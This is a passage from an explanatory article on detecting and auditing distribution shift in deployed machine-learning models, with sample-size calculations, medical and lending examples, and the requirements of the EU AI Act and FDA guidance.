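This is label shift. Reweighting the old labeled data with the exact new label frequencies corrected it and raised precision to 93.5%, but the model answered only 45.5% of requests. In practice, an engineer has to estimate those frequencies from unlabeled requests. With estimated frequencies, the model answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, so the guarantee no longer held.

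Concept shift was harder to repair. The researchers turned some of the model's confident right answers into wrong ones without changing the requests, so reweighting could not help. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the model answered only 51.7% of requests, roughly half as many as before. At 10%, no confidence threshold could meet the target, and the model had to decline every request.

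They also tested a monitor that labels 5% of traffic and checks for problems 40 times. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a concept shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. Small changes take many labels to detect. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 92.5%, an engineer needs about 540 labels for a single check to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Spreading that 5% over 40 checks raises the requirement to about 1,240 labels, and a monitor that labels 5% of requests would need almost 25,000 requests to collect them.

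*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks AI-written medical summaries and points doctors to important sentences the summary may have left out. The tool is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to leave at most 15% of omissions unflagged on average. This guarantee also requires the documents used for calibration and those in deployment to come from the same population. The researchers split each dataset at random, so their tests met this condition automatically. A hospital with different records would have to recalibrate the tool on its own documents.

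That takes at least 19 documents, because 0.85 to the power of 19 is just under 5%. With so few, the tool could certify a setting only if it missed nothing in any of them, and doctors would have to read a lot of flagged text. They would have less to read as the hospital labeled more documents.

### Labeling a random sample of real cases

The most direct way to measure a model's accuracy in use is to pick some of its recent cases at random, establish the correct answers, and count how many the model got right. This works for every kind of shift, including concept shift, without requiring us to know what has changed.

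For a sample of n cases and an observed accuracy a, the 95% margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). It is widest when a is 50%, where 400 cases give a margin of 4.9 percentage points either way. If the model makes no errors in the sample, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is too optimistic. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce a sample with no failures. If a model fails on 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A sample of 300 with no failures therefore puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

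| Random cases labeled | Margin if accuracy is near 50% | Margin if accuracy is near 90% | Upper limit on failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5.7 points | 3.4 points | 1.0% |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 2.9 points | 0.7% |
| 1,600 | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.2% |

Most organizations can afford to label samples of this size. If a hospital's model is about 90% accurate, having doctors check 400 scans every quarter would measure its accuracy to within about three percentage points. Comparing two quarters is less precise because both estimates have sampling error, so a change of less than about four points could be due to chance.

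An engineer needs many more cases when every group of users needs its own guarantee. Priye and colleagues calculated how many answered cases give an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision. If the model's true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 cases. Fifty groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in total, because the engineer must guard against any one of them passing by luck. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% limit, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

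Another AI model can provide labels more cheaply. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark which important sentences were missing from summaries, and compared its marks with those of two doctors. On hospital records, its F1 agreement with the doctors was 0.80, against 0.85 between the doctors themselves. On transcripts of consultations, the figures were 0.66 and 0.72. Such labels are close enough to the doctors' to be useful, but an audit based on them measures agreement with GPT-5, so doctors should check a random sample of the labels.

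### What an audit can miss

Labels can arrive long after a model makes its prediction. A bank can't tell whether a loan was a good decision until the borrower has had time to default, and a card company may learn of a fraud only when the customer disputes the charge. Leest and colleagues cite these delays as reasons companies monitor their inputs instead. An audit of loans with known outcomes describes people who applied a year or more ago. Label-free estimates are most useful during this wait, provided someone checks them when the labels arrive.

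**Rare failures.** If 2% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 400 contains about eight of them. If the model caught six of the eight, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. The hospital can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily among patients the model flagged or was unsure about, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This helps little with patients the model confidently calls healthy. If 0.5% of them are ill, labeling 200 more of them will find about one case.

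Acting on a model's predictions can distort the labels later used to check it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate soon, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the 60 cases. The records now show that 30 patients deteriorated, so the model appears to have been wrong about 70 of them, when it was wrong about only 40. Retraining on these records would teach it to underestimate the risk that such patients face without treatment. A lender has a similar problem because it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

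The lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and accept the losses in exchange for the information. A hospital can't withhold treatment from patients it believes to be in danger, but it can run the model for a few weeks before release, record the predictions without showing them to anyone, and compare them with what happens under ordinary care.

An audit in March cannot measure accuracy on images from a scanner that arrives in April. If the hospital spreads the same 400 labels over the quarter, at about 30 a week, it has a chance of noticing a large drop early. If accuracy suddenly fell from 90% to 60%, the errors among a typical week's 30 labels would rise from 3 to 12.

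### What the rules require

Three articles of the EU AI Act concern distribution shift in what the Act calls high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 10 requires the data for training, validating and testing a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The developer must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the developer must state that level in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the developer to have a plan for post-market monitoring, which involves collecting and analyzing data on how the system performs after release.

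These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law agreed in 2026, postpones the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

None of the three articles requires a random sample or sets a sample size or margin of error. A developer could follow Article 72 by monitoring only the inputs, which would miss any change in the right answers. Developers also often lack access to labels. For example, a company that sells a model to a hospital has the legal duty to monitor it, but needs a data-sharing agreement to get the diagnoses from the hospital.

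In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale. In 2021, it published principles with the Canadian and British regulators that call for data representing the intended patients and for monitoring of deployed models. The FDA can also approve certain future updates in advance, such as retraining on new data. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline and what should trigger a response. The request imposed no new requirements.

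### How a developer could show that data are representative

Nobody can confirm that a dataset is representative from the data alone, so a developer has to present evidence of how the cases were chosen. The developer first writes down the population, for example all adult chest scans at 40 named hospitals over the coming year. If those hospitals keep complete archives, the developer can draw test cases from them at random. The record of that draw then shows that the test set represents the archives, without comparing patients' characteristics.

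Most developers don't have such a list when they start, and use whatever data they can get. They can still compare the data with published figures for age, sex, scanner type and frequency of disease. A mismatch is a clear warning, but a match is weak evidence that the data represent the population, as the weighted vaccine surveys showed.

A training set doesn't need to match the population to produce a good model. Developers often include extra examples of rare groups on purpose, as with the waterbirds photographed on land, and the word "sufficiently" in Article 10 seems to allow this. The test set, however, must represent the population, or at least have known weights that correct for the difference.

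The strongest evidence a developer could offer before release is a silent trial at a random selection of the hospitals that will use the model, with doctors labeling a random sample of the scans. If the hospitals differ a lot, labeling 20 scans at each of 20 hospitals is better than labeling 400 at one, because 400 scans from one hospital give a precise estimate of accuracy for that hospital only. After release, the developer can repeat the check on live cases and publish the results with dates and sample sizes.
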